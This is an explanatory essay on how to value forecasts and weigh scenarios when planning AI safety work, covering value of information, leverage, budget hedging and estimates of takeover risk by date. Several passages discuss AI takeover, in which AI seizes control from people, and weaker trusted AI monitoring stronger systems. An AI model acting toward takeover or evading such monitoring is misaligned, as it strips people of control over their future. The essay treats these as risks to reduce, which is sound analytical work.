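A forecast is worth less as someone's probability of slow takeoff moves away from the threshold in either direction. Someone who thinks slow takeoff very likely will probably be right to choose A, so they seldom need a forecast to correct them. Someone who thinks it very unlikely will choose B and lose 45 points if they are wrong, but they expect that to happen rarely. The calculation also allows only one strategy or the other, whereas people who can divide their effort may benefit from smaller changes in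 probability.

### What makes a forecast valuable

A forecast can be accurate or surprising without being valuable. If a respected research group lowered the commenter's probability of slow takeoff from 80% to 50%, people would probably talk about it for months, but A would still be the better strategy. A change from 11% to 9% would attract little attention, but it would make B the better strategy. Even then, switching would add only half a percentage point to the chance of success, because at 9%, B has a 5% chance and A has 4.5%.

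A forecast is valuable only if it has some chance of changing what a person does and the new action has a noticeably better payoff. Even a forecast about human survival is worthless if one action is best in every scenario.

Finding better actions can therefore make forecasting more useful. Suppose researchers improve strategy B so that it works 30% of the time in fast takeoff and still 5% of the time in slow takeoff. The commenter still prefers A without a forecast, but certainty is now worth six points instead of one. The threshold also rises from 10% to 40%, so a forecaster needs to be only about 86% accurate to change the commenter's mind. A 90% accurate forecast, which used to be worthless, is now worth 1.8 points.

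A forecast would be worth much more to the invented foundation that had to choose between emergency planning and a research institute. The foundation put the probabilities of fast, slow and no takeoff at 30%, 50% and 20%, and its best choice, the institute, had an expected value of 5.7. If it knew which scenario was coming, it would fund planning before a fast takeoff and the institute otherwise, for an expected value of 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 9 + 0.2 × 3 = 8.1. Certainty would therefore be worth 2.4, or more than two-fifths of the 5.7 it could expect without it, compared with one-fortieth for the commenter. The foundation is also close to the threshold for switching to planning, which becomes the better choice once the probability of fast takeoff passes about 34%, if the other two probabilities shrink in proportion.

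The foundation's 2.4 and the commenter's one percentage point can't be added because they are on different scales. Even when two decision-makers both measure their gains in money, those gains can be compared in more than one way. Raiffa and Schlaifer use the increase in expected utility, which is the payoff after allowing for the person's attitude to risk. Howard uses the most that the person should pay for the information. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* advises against comparing increases in utility when attitudes to risk matter.

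### Why better information never hurts a lone decision-maker

None of the values in the table is negative, because someone who hears a forecast can always ignore it and do what they would have done anyway. The forecast therefore cannot leave them worse off on average. I. J. Good, who coined the phrase "intelligence explosion", published a short proof of this in 1967. L. J. Savage had already proved it in 1954, as Graves (1989) mentions in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners in a paper that Hosiasson published in 1931 and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

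The proof compares choosing a single action now, to use whatever the forecaster would have reported, with waiting for the report and choosing the best action given what it says. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes this as comparing the maximum of an average with the average of the maxima. The average of the maxima is always at least as large.

The guarantee applies only on average. If the commenter listens to a forecaster who is right 99% of the time, there is a 0.8% chance that takeoff will be slow and the forecaster will predict a fast one. The commenter would then switch to B, lowering the chance of survival from 50% to 5%.

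Good's proof compares having a forecast with having none, while the statistician David Blackwell compared one source of information with another in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). He adopted a definition from three earlier writers, in which one source is more informative than another if, for any set of actions, anyone using it can match every result that the other makes possible. He proved that the more informative source is at least as good as the other for everyone who maximises expected value, whatever their prior.

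Suppose a forecaster is right 90% of the time in each scenario. An assistant passes on the forecasts but secretly reverses one in eight, chosen at random, so the assistant's version is right 80% of the time. Anyone with the original forecasts could do the same reversing themselves, so they can do at least as well as someone who has only the assistant's version. Blackwell proved in 1951 that a source is more informative than a noisier copy of itself. He also proved the converse for two scenarios, that if one source is more informative than another, adding noise to the first can reproduce the second. Sherman and Stein later extended the converse to more than two scenarios, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gave a new and more general proof.

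Many forecasts cannot be ranked in this way. For example, a nervous forecaster might always predict fast takeoff when it is coming, but also predict it in 30% of the cases where takeoff will be slow. A cautious forecaster might never raise a false alarm but miss 30% of fast takeoffs. The nervous forecaster is no use to the commenter, because slow takeoff still has a 55% probability after a prediction of fast takeoff. The cautious one is worth 0.7 points, because the commenter can trust a prediction of fast takeoff completely. For someone who starts with only a 2% probability of slow takeoff, the cautious forecaster is useless and the nervous one is worth 0.63 points. Both people need to know how often each forecaster raises false alarms and how often each one misses a fast takeoff, because no single accuracy score can rank the forecasters correctly for both of them.

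The results of Good and Blackwell depend on several assumptions:

- The forecast costs nothing and causes no delay, and the same actions are still available afterwards.
- The decision-maker knows how reliable the forecaster is in each scenario.
- They revise their probabilities by Bayes' rule and then choose the action with the highest expected payoff.
- Hearing the forecast does not change the payoffs or the chance of each scenario.
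- Nobody else acts differently because the decision-maker has the forecast or might get it.

Schwarz gives examples in which free information does harm because such assumptions fail. Learning the ending of a crime novel may spoil the reader's enjoyment, which changes the payoff. In another example, a psychologist puts a dollar in whichever of two boxes she expects a person to choose without any evidence, so the person can count on getting the dollar by choosing uninformed. The person then receives a note saying which box holds the dollar, with a 90% chance of being correct. According to causal decision theory, a standard theory of rational choice, someone who reads the note will follow it and expect only 90 cents. Takeoff forecasts can break the last two assumptions much more seriously, for example by making developers race.

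Good's proof also assumes that people learn the new evidence for certain, but someone following AI may hear only a doubtful rumour that a company has automated its research. Graves showed that the expected value of free information is never negative even when the evidence is uncertain, provided people revise their beliefs using a rule proposed by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey.

### Can anyone trust the probabilities?

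Many people would object that takeoff probabilities are too unreliable for these calculations. The commenter's 80% could as easily have been 40% or 95%. A result such as "0.63 points" looks like a measurement even though it is calculated from a guess.

The list of options may also be incomplete. According to the LessWrong post *Value of Information*, decision analysis tends to assume a "small world", in which the model is complete and unbiased. When choosing a career, for example, the post says finding the options is probably harder than picking one. The same may be true in AI safety. If research on takeoff led someone to think of a third strategy, that could be its most valuable result, but the commenter's calculation would not include it.

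Raiffa and Schlaifer accept part of this criticism. They think people must first use intuition to select a few reasonable options, and should use formal methods only on the parts of a problem where they expect the effort to be worthwhile. But they also think that decisions made without explicit probabilities and payoffs are essentially arbitrary. People who won't assign a probability to fast takeoff still have to decide how much to prepare for it.

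They can often make that decision without an exact number. The commenter only needs to know whether the probability of slow takeoff is above 10%. If every figure from 40% to 95% seems defensible, A is the best choice throughout that range. A perfect forecast is worth 3 points if the probability is 40% and 0.25 points if it is 95%, so the commenter should refuse to buy one at a price equal to 4 points, even if they can't say which probability in the range is right.

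If the range runs from 5% to 50%, it includes the threshold, so the person can't tell which strategy is better. But certainty is worth at least 2.25 points everywhere in that range, so a perfect forecast would clearly be worth getting if it meant giving up the equivalent of one point. Deciding whether to do more research can therefore be easier than choosing a strategy without it.

Good believed that comparisons between probabilities were more fundamental than exact values, which he used for simplicity. He pointed out that people can improve their beliefs by combining judgements such as "this is more likely than that". Someone might be unable to choose between 60% and 80% for slow takeoff but still be confident that it is more likely than fast takeoff. With the commenter's strategies, that is enough to choose A.

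Other theorists don't assume a single prior. *Blackwell without Priors* (2025) considers a decision-maker with a set of plausible priors, who works out each action's worst expected payoff across the set and chooses the action for which it is highest. The set contains every prior that would produce the same overall frequency of each signal. If the signals distinguish the scenarios well enough, only one prior remains. Doctors could narrow the set this way for an illness they see thousands of times, but there are no past takeoffs from which to count how often each warning sign appears.

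Free information may also leave people who choose by the worst case worse off. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) find that when probabilities are not well specified, the value of information can be negative, depending on a person's attitude to the ambiguity. As an invented example, suppose that slow takeoff has a known probability of 50%. One plan always works in slow takeoff and never in fast, while a safer plan works 40% of the time in either, so the first plan is better. Then a forecaster of unknown quality, who may be right anywhere from 10% to 90% of the time, makes a prediction. Whatever the prediction is, the plausible probability of slow takeoff now runs from 10% to 90%. Someone who looks only at the worst case will switch to the safer plan, because the first plan's chance of success could be as low as 10%. Listening to the forecaster has reduced their chance of success from 50%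 to 40%.

People can avoid this loss by deciding in advance what they will do after each prediction and keeping to the plan. Blackwell's 1951 result also covers people who judge such plans by how they do in the worst scenario, and *Informativeness of Experiments for min max and max min Decision Rules* (2011) extends his theorem to worst-case rules. In the example, the best plan is to ignore the forecaster. An institution that expects to panic at an unreliable forecast should agree on its response beforehand, or not commission it.

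Thresholds help when the prior is in doubt, but they depend on the payoffs, which may be just as uncertain. In the commenter's example, the threshold is B's chance of success divided by A's chance in slow takeoff. If those chances were 15% and 20% instead of 5% and 50%, the threshold would be 75% instead of 10%. The commenter's prior of 80% would then be close to the threshold, certainty about takeoff speed would add three percentage points to the chance of success, and a forecaster who was right only 58% of the time could change the choice. The commenter would do well to find out how much A and B can achieve in each kind of takeoff before seeking a better estimate of takeoff speed.

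## Weighing scenarios by how much one can change in them

The most probable scenario is not always the one to plan for, because people may be unable to do much about it. Someone deciding how to spend a year needs to know how likely each scenario is, and also how much good the year's work would do if that scenario occurred. The second quantity is the work's leverage, and the weight of a scenario is the product of the two:

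weight = probability × leverage

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher gives slow takeoff a 75% probability and fast takeoff 25%. A year of preparing for slow takeoff would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points if takeoff is slow, and a year of preparing for fast takeoff would lower it by 0.05 points if takeoff is fast. Multiplying each reduction by the probability of its scenario gives slow takeoff a weight of 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.0075 and fast takeoff a weight of 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125. The researcher should therefore prepare for fast takeoff, even though slow takeoff is three times as likely.

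A dangerous scenario can still have low leverage. Extra work achieves nothing if catastrophe is certain, or if everything will go well without it. When work does *k* times as much good in fast takeoff as in slow, fast takeoff deserves priority once its probability exceeds 1 / (1 + *k*). That threshold is 25% if *k* is 3, about 9% if *k* is 10, and about 0.5% if *k* is 200.

### Why early work might aim at fast takeoff

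In 2014, Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued from leverage that safety researchers should focus on scenarios with a fast takeoff, because extra work does more good where other people will do less. They did not claim that a fast takeoff was likely, and they would prefer a slow one.

This argument holds only if safety work has diminishing returns. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, explains why returns should diminish when nobody knows how hard a problem is. If a solution seems about equally likely to take 100, 1,000 or 10,000 researcher-years, each tenfold increase in total work adds about the same amount to the chance of success. Going from 100 researcher-years to 1,000 therefore helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000, which takes ten times as much work. An extra researcher-year is worth about ten times as much when the total is 100 as when it is 1,000.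 Cotton-Barratt warns that a different rate of diminishing returns could substantially change his results.

If a slow takeoff brought hundreds of times as much safety work, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord guess it might, even a very unlikely fast takeoff would deserve priority. But the ratio depends on when takeoff starts. Suppose 1,000 people work on safety each year before takeoff, and 10,000 work on it each year during a slow takeoff that lasts five years. If takeoff starts in two years, a fast one gets 2,000 researcher-years of work and a slow one gets 52,000, or 26 times as much. If it starts in twenty years, the totals are 20,000 and 70,000, a ratio of only 3.5. Fast takeoff is therefore most neglected when it also comes soon, and Cotton-Barratt expects today's work to suit AI that comes soon better than AI that comes late.

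A scenario's leverage also falls as more people work on it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought that the safety community of 2014 was already concentrating on fast takeoff. If most researchers study fast takeoff and few study the problems that companies will neglect in a slow one, the next researcher may do more good by joining the smaller group.

Cotton-Barratt quantified a similar choice between timelines, using estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. He compared safety work for AI that arrives "soon" (within twenty years of 2015) with work for AI that arrives "later" (in the fifty years after that).

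| What they compared | Lowest estimate | Median | Highest estimate | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of AI soon, divided by probability of AI later | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.7 | 10 |
| Relevance of today's work if AI comes soon, divided by its relevance if AI comes later | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |
| Total work the later problem will receive, divided by total for the soon problem | 1.4 | 10 | 30 | 21 |
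| Work done so far on the later problem, divided by work so far on the soon problem | 1 | 3 | 10 | 10 |

In his first model, work done today has no effect on how much other people do. Multiplying the first three medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on the earlier problem is about three times as valuable, even though that problem is less than a quarter as likely. In his second model, work attracts more work, so adding 1% to all the work ever done on a problem keeps the total 1% higher until the solution is needed. A field with many more years to grow is then no longer at a disadvantage. The result is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on the later problem about one and a half times as valuable.

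Cotton-Barratt chose the two models to err in opposite directions and expects the truth to lie between them. He concludes that neither problem is better to work on by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good opportunity in one is often better than a typical opportunity in the other. He also thinks work on the later problem is useful mainly for attracting more people to it.

### Whether the problem can be solved in time

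Extra work can't help in a fast takeoff that is already hopeless. A commenter on Cotton-Barratt and Ord's article raised this possibility by linking to a curve of the chance of success. On an S-shaped curve, the chance stays near zero until people have done a lot of work, then climbs steeply and levels off. If a fast takeoff would leave people on the flat part at the bottom, they should focus their work on a slow takeoff, which might put them on the steep part.

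The person who replied thought this called for only a modest adjustment, because no argument about the problem's difficulty is very robust. They also pointed out that such a curve is most plausible on a logarithmic scale, where each step along the axis multiplies the amount of work. On that scale, the bottom of the curve can look flat even though extra work is most productive there, as these invented figures show.

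| Total work (researcher-years) | Chance of success | Average gain from each extra researcher-year before the next row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.89 points |
| 10 | 10% | 0.44 points |
| 100 | 50% | 0.044 points |
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.0009 points |
| 10,000 | 98% | |

Each extra researcher-year does the most good between 1 and 10 researcher-years, where the chance of success is lowest, even though a graph of these figures on a logarithmic scale would be steepest between 10 and 1,000.

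People could reasonably expect an S-shape on an ordinary scale only if they understood the problem very well. For example, if everyone knew that a solution would take at least 1,000 researcher-years and that a fast takeoff allowed only 100, extra work aimed at a fast takeoff would be wasted. Someone who thinks alignment needs decades of theory, with each result building on the last, holds roughly this view.

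The more neglected fast takeoff is, the more confident someone must be that it is hopeless before they focus on slow takeoff instead. Suppose extra work would do 100 times as much good in a fast takeoff as in a slow one, if the problem is solvable in both. Then a 99% probability that fast takeoff is hopeless would cancel that advantage. If the work would do only three times as much good, a 67% probability would be enough.

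People may also be able to change little in a slow takeoff, because others will deal with the problem anyway. The economist Robin Hanson argued this in 2017 on his blog Overcoming Bias. He thinks the main reason for society to work on AI risk now is "foom", in which one small team's AI becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined within hours to months. Many companies and governments are already more powerful than any individual, and law, competition, social norms and politics keep them largely under control. Hanson sees no clear reason why the same methods should fail with AI that improves more gradually, and he thinks people will deal with new problems better once they understand the systems. His comparison is weakest where organisations behave well because their staff can refuse orders or report crimes. A company run by AI might have no such staff.

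Hanson agrees with Cotton-Barratt and Ord that early work matters most if takeoff is fast, but he concludes that if foom is improbable, early work on AI risk may have little value at all. A safety researcher can compare the weights of fast and slow takeoff to decide which scenario to work on. But both weights may be small, and a foundation that could fund vaccines instead needs to know how large they are.

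### Forethought's estimates for 2027, 2035 and 2045

Preventing a catastrophe does more good if the future that follows is a good one. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026), a rough research note, adds this consideration to the usual argument about neglect. It compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

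These are timelines, not forecasts of takeoff speed, but according to the note, takeoff is likely to be slower if it begins later. This is partly because an intelligence explosion in 2027 would probably depend on software, while a later one would be more likely to depend on producing chips. As Davidson pointed out, an early takeoff can also be gradual, so the estimates for 2027 cover gradual takeoffs as well as fast ones.

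The authors divide efforts to improve the long-term future into two kinds. Some reduce the risk of AI takeover, in which AI seizes control from people. Others improve the future that people will have if they avoid a takeover, for example by making it harder to use AI in a coup. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding takeover and *V* the value of the future if people do avoid it. *V* runs from 0, the value of a future after takeover, to 1, the best future people could achieve. Then:

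takeover impact = increase in *P* × *V*

trajectory impact = increase in *V* × *P*

Suppose, for illustration, that *P* is 80% and *V* is 0.25. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025, while raising *V* by 0.01 adds 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. The value of each kind of work depends on others succeeding at the other kind.

To estimate *V* for each date, Mia and Will, who wrote the note, assume that almost all of the expected value lies in futures close to the best possible. They then multiply the probabilities of avoiding four obstacles to such a future. Each probability is conditional on there being no takeover and on people having avoided the obstacles listed above it in the note's table.

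| Probability of | Mia: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | Will: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures in how people revise and combine their values | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
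| **Value of the future without takeover, as reported** | **0.21** | **0.27** | **0.14** | **0.044** | **0.068** | **0.043** |

Extreme concentration of power means that fewer than twenty people control nearly all the world's resources. For 2027, Mia gives China a 10% chance of a decisive strategic advantage and the United States an 85% chance. Mia puts the risk of extreme concentration at about 50% if China has that advantage and 22% if the United States does. The overall risk is therefore 0.10 × 50% + 0.85 × 22%, or about 24%, and the 76% in the table is the chance of avoiding it. Most of the other entries have less support, and Mia calls several of them "illegible guesses".

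Mia and Will both find that preventing takeover is worth most in 2035. Mia values a future without takeover at 0.27 in 2035 and 0.21 in 2027, a ratio of about 1.3. Will values it at 0.068 and 0.044, a ratio of about 1.5. Someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in 2035 should therefore focus on 2027 only if they could cut the risk there by at least about 1.3 points, by Mia's figures, or 1.5 points, by Will's.

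The rule treats the two dates as equally likely. If someone thinks 2027 is half as likely as 2035, the required advantage doubles. A one-point cut in 2035 then equals in value a cut in 2027 of about 2.6 points on Mia's figures or 3.1 on Will's.

For 2045 to deserve priority over 2035, the reduction in risk would have to be 93% greater according to Mia and 58% greater according to Will. Mia's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not the 0.14 in the note. Correcting this would lower Mia's figure to roughly 75% but leave the three dates in the same order.

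The authors rate 2045 low mainly because they think China and other authoritarian countries would have more influence by then. They rate 2027 below 2035 mainly because a sudden takeoff would make it easier for a few people to seize power. Someone who doubts that Chinese leadership would make the future so much worse would rate 2045 higher.

Will's estimates are much lower than Mia's, mainly because Will thinks people with good enough values are much less likely to hold power. This hardly affects the choice between dates, which depends on ratios, but it matters a great deal for the choice between kinds of work. A one-percentage-point cut in takeover risk in 2035 is worth 0.0027 to Mia and 0.00068 to Will, so Will has more reason than Mia to work on improving futures in which takeover is avoided.

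The best date also depends on what a person has to offer. The authors find it plausible that researchers and policy specialists who already know the field can meet the condition for 2027, because skilled people would be scarcer than money. They doubt that funders can, since it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in such a short time. With a later and slower takeoff, funders might be able to hire human-level AI researchers in large numbers. Resources can also grow in the meantime. Forethought puts the past growth of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, at 10–25% a year. At that rate, the movement's resources would grow two- to sixfold between 2027 and 2035. But by then, governments and other donors might already have funded the best opportunities.

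For work that improves the future after takeover has been avoided, the authors tentatively favour 2045. They expect takeover to be less likely on longer timelines, partly because a slower takeoff would let people use weaker, trusted AI to monitor and constrain stronger systems. However, they acknowledge that today's models may be unusually easy to align because they learn from human writing, and that later AI may learn in some other way. The authors can't tell whether people could raise *V* by more in 2027 or in 2045.

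Mia and Will warn readers not to rely on their ranking of the dates. A slightly different model, or estimates made on a different day, could easily have led them to value short timelines most. They first expected longer timelines to lead to better futures, but changed their minds when they considered China's growing influence. If Mia had given 2027 the same chances as 2035 in the table's last two rows, raising one by only eight points and the other by five, the values for the two dates would have been almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.27.

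### When leverage deserves more study than probability

A career decision can depend more on how much difference a person's work can make than on when powerful AI arrives. A 2026 post from the blog Multiplier gives the example of someone choosing between a two-year master's degree in public policy and starting work at once. The degree would make them 40% more effective in each year from 2029 to 2036, but they would miss working in 2027 and 2028. The post takes AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's rough estimates of when the most important decisions about AI will happen and multiplies them by guesses about how much a person's work will matter in each period.

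| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage multiplier | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Without the multipliers, starting work immediately scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60, and taking the degree scores 1.4 × 45 = 63. With them, starting immediately scores about 87 and taking the degree about 61. The author crudely adapted the multipliers from answers to a different question in an internal survey in 2024, and admits they may be "totally wrong".

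Starting at once is better if work before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of work from 2029 to 2036, so this choice does not need an exact multiplier. Someone confident that the multiplier was between 2 and 10 would gain nothing by narrowing it down, while someone who thought it might be anywhere from 0.5 to 3 would have good reason to study it before enrolling.

The calculation for valuing a forecast also works for research on leverage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder gives fast takeoff a probability of 30% and slow takeoff 70%. A grant aimed at slow takeoff does 1 unit of good if takeoff is slow. A grant aimed at fast takeoff does either 1 unit or 5 units if takeoff is fast, and the funder thinks these equally likely. The average is 3, so the fast grant is worth 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 and the slow one 0.7. The funder could commission one of two studies:

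- A study of probability will move the chance of fast takeoff to either 20% or 40%, with equal likelihood. At 20% the funder would choose the slow grant, worth 0.8, and at 40% the fast one, worth 1.2. The average is 1.0, so the study is worth 0.1.
- A study of leverage will reveal whether the fast grant does 1 unit of good or 5. If the answer is 1, the funder would choose the slow grant, worth 0.7. If it is 5, the fast grant is worth 1.5. The average is 1.1, so the study is worth 0.2.

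Studying leverage is worth twice as much because leverage is more uncertain here and could change the decision by a wider margin. The Oxford estimates from 2015 show a similar pattern. The highest and lowest estimates differed by a factor of 10 for relative probability, and by factors of 6 and 21 for relevance and total work, which together determine leverage in the first model. Combining all the lowest estimates makes work on the later problem about eight times as valuable as work on the sooner one, while combining all the highest makes work on the sooner problem about 150 times as valuable.

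This comparison is not entirely fair, because the researchers discussed the probabilities before estimating them but did not discuss the rest. Cotton-Barratt found the lack of earlier attention encouraging, since people might narrow the range quite easily by sharing their reasons. For instance, researchers can count how many people work on each problem and ask which projects could use more money within a year.

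Other parts of leverage may stay uncertain even after takeoff. People can then see whether the takeoff was fast, but not what would have happened without a particular research group. An estimate of leverage also applies to fewer people than a forecast of takeoff speed does. A funder and an engineer can use the same probability of a fast takeoff but may have very different leverage if one happens.

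### Planning only for worlds where one's work matters

Card players sometimes play as if the next card will be the one they need, because they lose with any other card. Someone who thinks alignment is probably too hard might likewise assume that it will turn out to be easy, and work only on what would help in that case. This can be sensible if the assumption is plausible and nothing else would help. It becomes dangerous when people add more assumptions. If a plan depends on five independent assumptions, each with a 50% chance of being true, there is only about a 3% chance that all of them hold, and other plans may help much more in the remaining 97% of cases.

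People may also start to believe what they have assumed. In the Multiplier example, the years before 2029 get 44% of the weight but only 15% of the important decisions. A person who spends years preparing for 2028 may start to talk as if disaster in 2028 were likely. Cotton-Barratt worries that a large amount of work on early AI could look like confidence that AI is coming soon, and then look foolish if AI does not arrive. People might then pay less attention to the danger of AI that comes later.

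He also points to a bias in the other direction. Someone may be right to give early AI a 1% chance and prepare for it, but 99 times out of 100 the work will look like a waste afterwards. Few people want to spend twenty years on work that will probably look wasted, so the field may put too little effort into unlikely scenarios where its work would matter a lot.

People are tempted to exaggerate their own leverage. A researcher who has spent ten years on a method has reason to find the scenarios where it works more interesting. It would help to have someone who works on a different problem make the estimate, and to ask what else has to go right. Forethought's split between avoiding takeover and improving what follows is one way to approach that second question.

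A plan can also do harm in the scenarios it ignores. In another invented example, an aggressive campaign for emergency controls on AI does 10 units of good if takeoff is fast and 2 units of harm if it is slow, because governments stop listening. If fast takeoff has a probability of 10%, the campaign has an expected value of 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, so it does more harm than good on average despite its high leverage in fast takeoff. Other work keeps some of its value when the expected scenario doesn't happen. Forethought mentions that research aimed at short timelines builds a community that could move to other problems if timelines are longer.

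Cotton-Barratt and Ord also limit their advice because some people's decisions may affect how likely a fast takeoff is. A technical researcher can reasonably assume a fast takeoff, since early work matters most in that scenario, but people who choose the field's overall strategy should not. For example, AI modelled closely on the brain might be very hard to understand and control, which would make it a terrible choice if takeoff were certain to be fast. But being hard to understand might also make it harder for such an AI to improve itself, so building it could make a fast takeoff less likely. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think people should perhaps prefer it for that reason.

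## Dividing effort when the scenario stays uncertain

The commenter with strategies A and B could use only one of them, so most forecasts were worthless. Funders and governments can usually divide their effort among several scenarios. This makes certainty somewhat less valuable, because part of the money is already going toward the right scenario, but it makes modest evidence more valuable, because even a small change in the probabilities is a reason to move some money.

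### A budget split between fast and slow takeoff

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a foundation has $10 million and gives fast takeoff a probability of 20% and slow takeoff 80%. Money spent preparing for one does nothing in the other. The stakes are equal, meaning that a given sum does as much good in fast takeoff, if that happens, as it would in slow takeoff. Returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of the money adds the same amount of good. Cotton-Barratt's reasoning about problems of unknown difficulty leads to roughly this pattern. If *F* is the money for fast takeoff and *S* the money for slow takeoff:

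expected payoff = 0.2 × log(*F*) + 0.8 × log(*S*)

With logarithmic returns, an extra dollar does good in inverse proportion to the amount already spent. Weighted by probability, it is worth 0.2 / *F* if it goes to fast takeoff and 0.8 / *S* if it goes to slow takeoff. If these values differ, the foundation can do more good by moving money to the option with the higher value. They are equal when *F* is $2 million and *S* is $8 million, so the best split matches the probabilities.

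If the foundation knew which takeoff was coming, it could spend everything on that one and would need only $6.06 million to do as much good, on average, as it does by splitting $10 million. Knowing the scenario is therefore worth up to $3.94 million, about 39% of the budget.

Now suppose that a forecaster is right 80% of the time in either scenario. As in the commenter's case, a prediction of fast takeoff makes the two scenarios equally likely, so the foundation would split its money evenly. A prediction of slow takeoff raises the probability of slow takeoff to 94%, so the foundation would put $9.4 million into preparing for slow takeoff and $0.6 million into preparing for fast. With the forecast, $8.81 million does as much good on average as $10 million without it, so the forecast is worth about 12% of the budget.

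The same forecast was worth nothing to the commenter, whose choice changed only at a single threshold, but the foundation's best split changes whenever the probability does. Adjusting to a small change is still worth little. If the probability of fast takeoff rises from 20% to 25%, adjusting the split is worth 0.7% of the budget. If it rises from 20% to 50%, a change six times as large, adjusting is worth 20%, or about 27 times as much.

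If the stakes are unequal, the best split funds each scenario in proportion to its probability multiplied by how much good a given sum would do in it. For example, if slow takeoff were four times as likely as fast takeoff, but a given sum did four times as much good in fast takeoff, a foundation should divide its money evenly between the two.

### Testing the assumption about returns

Logarithmic returns may exaggerate the case for hedging because, under them, spending nothing on a scenario is infinitely bad if that scenario occurs. With square-root returns, spending nothing achieves nothing, and doubling the money increases the good it does by about 41%. The best split is then proportional to the squares of the probabilities, so the foundation puts $0.6 million into fast takeoff and $9.4 million into slow takeoff. Knowing the scenario for certain is worth 32% of the budget, and the 80% accurate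 forecast is worth about 10%.

The table also shows what forecasts would be worth if the foundation had square-root returns but had to spend the whole budget on one scenario. Each figure is the share of the budget it could give up for the forecast and still do as much good as it would without the forecast.

| Accuracy of the forecast | Logarithmic returns, split budget | Square-root returns, split budget | Square-root returns, one scenario only |
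|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.3% | 0.9% | 0 |
| 80% | 12% | 10% | 0 |
| 90% | 22% | 19% | 21% |
| 100% | 39% | 32% | 36% |

The last two columns differ only in whether the foundation can hedge. Hedging lowers the value of certainty from 36% to 32% and raises the value of the 80% accurate forecast from zero to 10%. A 60% accurate forecast is worth around 1% of the budget to a foundation that can hedge, so it would have to be cheap to be worth buying.

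These results depend on diminishing returns. If every dollar did the same amount of good, the foundation should spend everything on slow takeoff and would again be in the commenter's position. It would have a similar problem if its best project were an institute that needed $9 million to open, since half the money may do much less than half the good.

### The link to Kelly's gambler

The logarithmic example has the same mathematics as a betting problem in Kelly's *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956). A gambler hears the results of baseball games over a private wire before other people do. The teams are equally matched and the bets pay even money, but the wire sometimes gives the wrong result.

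Suppose the wire is right 80% of the time. A gambler who bets everything on every game has the highest expected wealth, but an 11% chance of having any money left after ten games. Kelly's gambler puts 80% of the money on the team that the wire favours and 20% on the other. The two bets partly cancel out, which makes this the same as betting 60% on the favoured team and keeping the rest. In the long run, the gambler's money grows by about 21% per game, faster than with any other fixed split.

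Kelly proved that the wire raises the gambler's maximum growth rate by exactly the amount of information it carries about the result. *Information* is meant here in Claude Shannon's technical sense and is measured in bits. One bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. *Jarzynski-type equalities in gambling* (2015) describes this quantity, the mutual information between the signal and the result, as the financial value of the signal.

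The foundation can value a forecast in the same way. At 20% and 80%, its uncertainty about takeoff is:

−(0.2 × log₂ 0.2 + 0.8 × log₂ 0.8) = 0.72 bits

With logarithmic returns, each bit of information is worth as much as doubling the budget. Removing all 0.72 bits of uncertainty is therefore worth 1 − 2^(−0.72), or 39%, of the budget. The 80% accurate forecast provides 0.18 bits, so it is worth 12% of the budget.

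Two other features of Kelly's problem also apply to the foundation. A gambler who follows the rule can lose money on any single race but never goes broke, as *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices* (2018) notes, and a tip unrelated to the race adds nothing. For the foundation, there is a 4% chance that the forecaster will predict slow takeoff and a fast one will follow. Work on fast takeoff will then still have received some money, but $0.6 million instead of $2 million.

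Kelly used logarithms because his gambler reinvests the winnings from game to game, so gains and losses multiply. That reason does not apply to takeoff, which will happen at most once. Kelly pointed out that a gambler who could bet one dollar a week, but could not reinvest the winnings, should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return. A foundation therefore needs some other reason to split its money, such as evidence that safety work has diminishing returns.

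### Ord's case for broad timelines

Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) that most people should spread their expectations about AI over a wide range of dates. He is writing about when AI will transform the world rather than how quickly, but the planning problem is similar. Because well-informed experts disagree so much, he argues, anyone with a narrow forecast must think many equally capable people are almost certainly wrong. His own median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to a hundred years away.

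Many of the experts' own forecasts cover a wide range of dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has a median of 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord reads his forecast as giving a 28% chance that this will happen in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the following one and 24% after that. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being unprepared.

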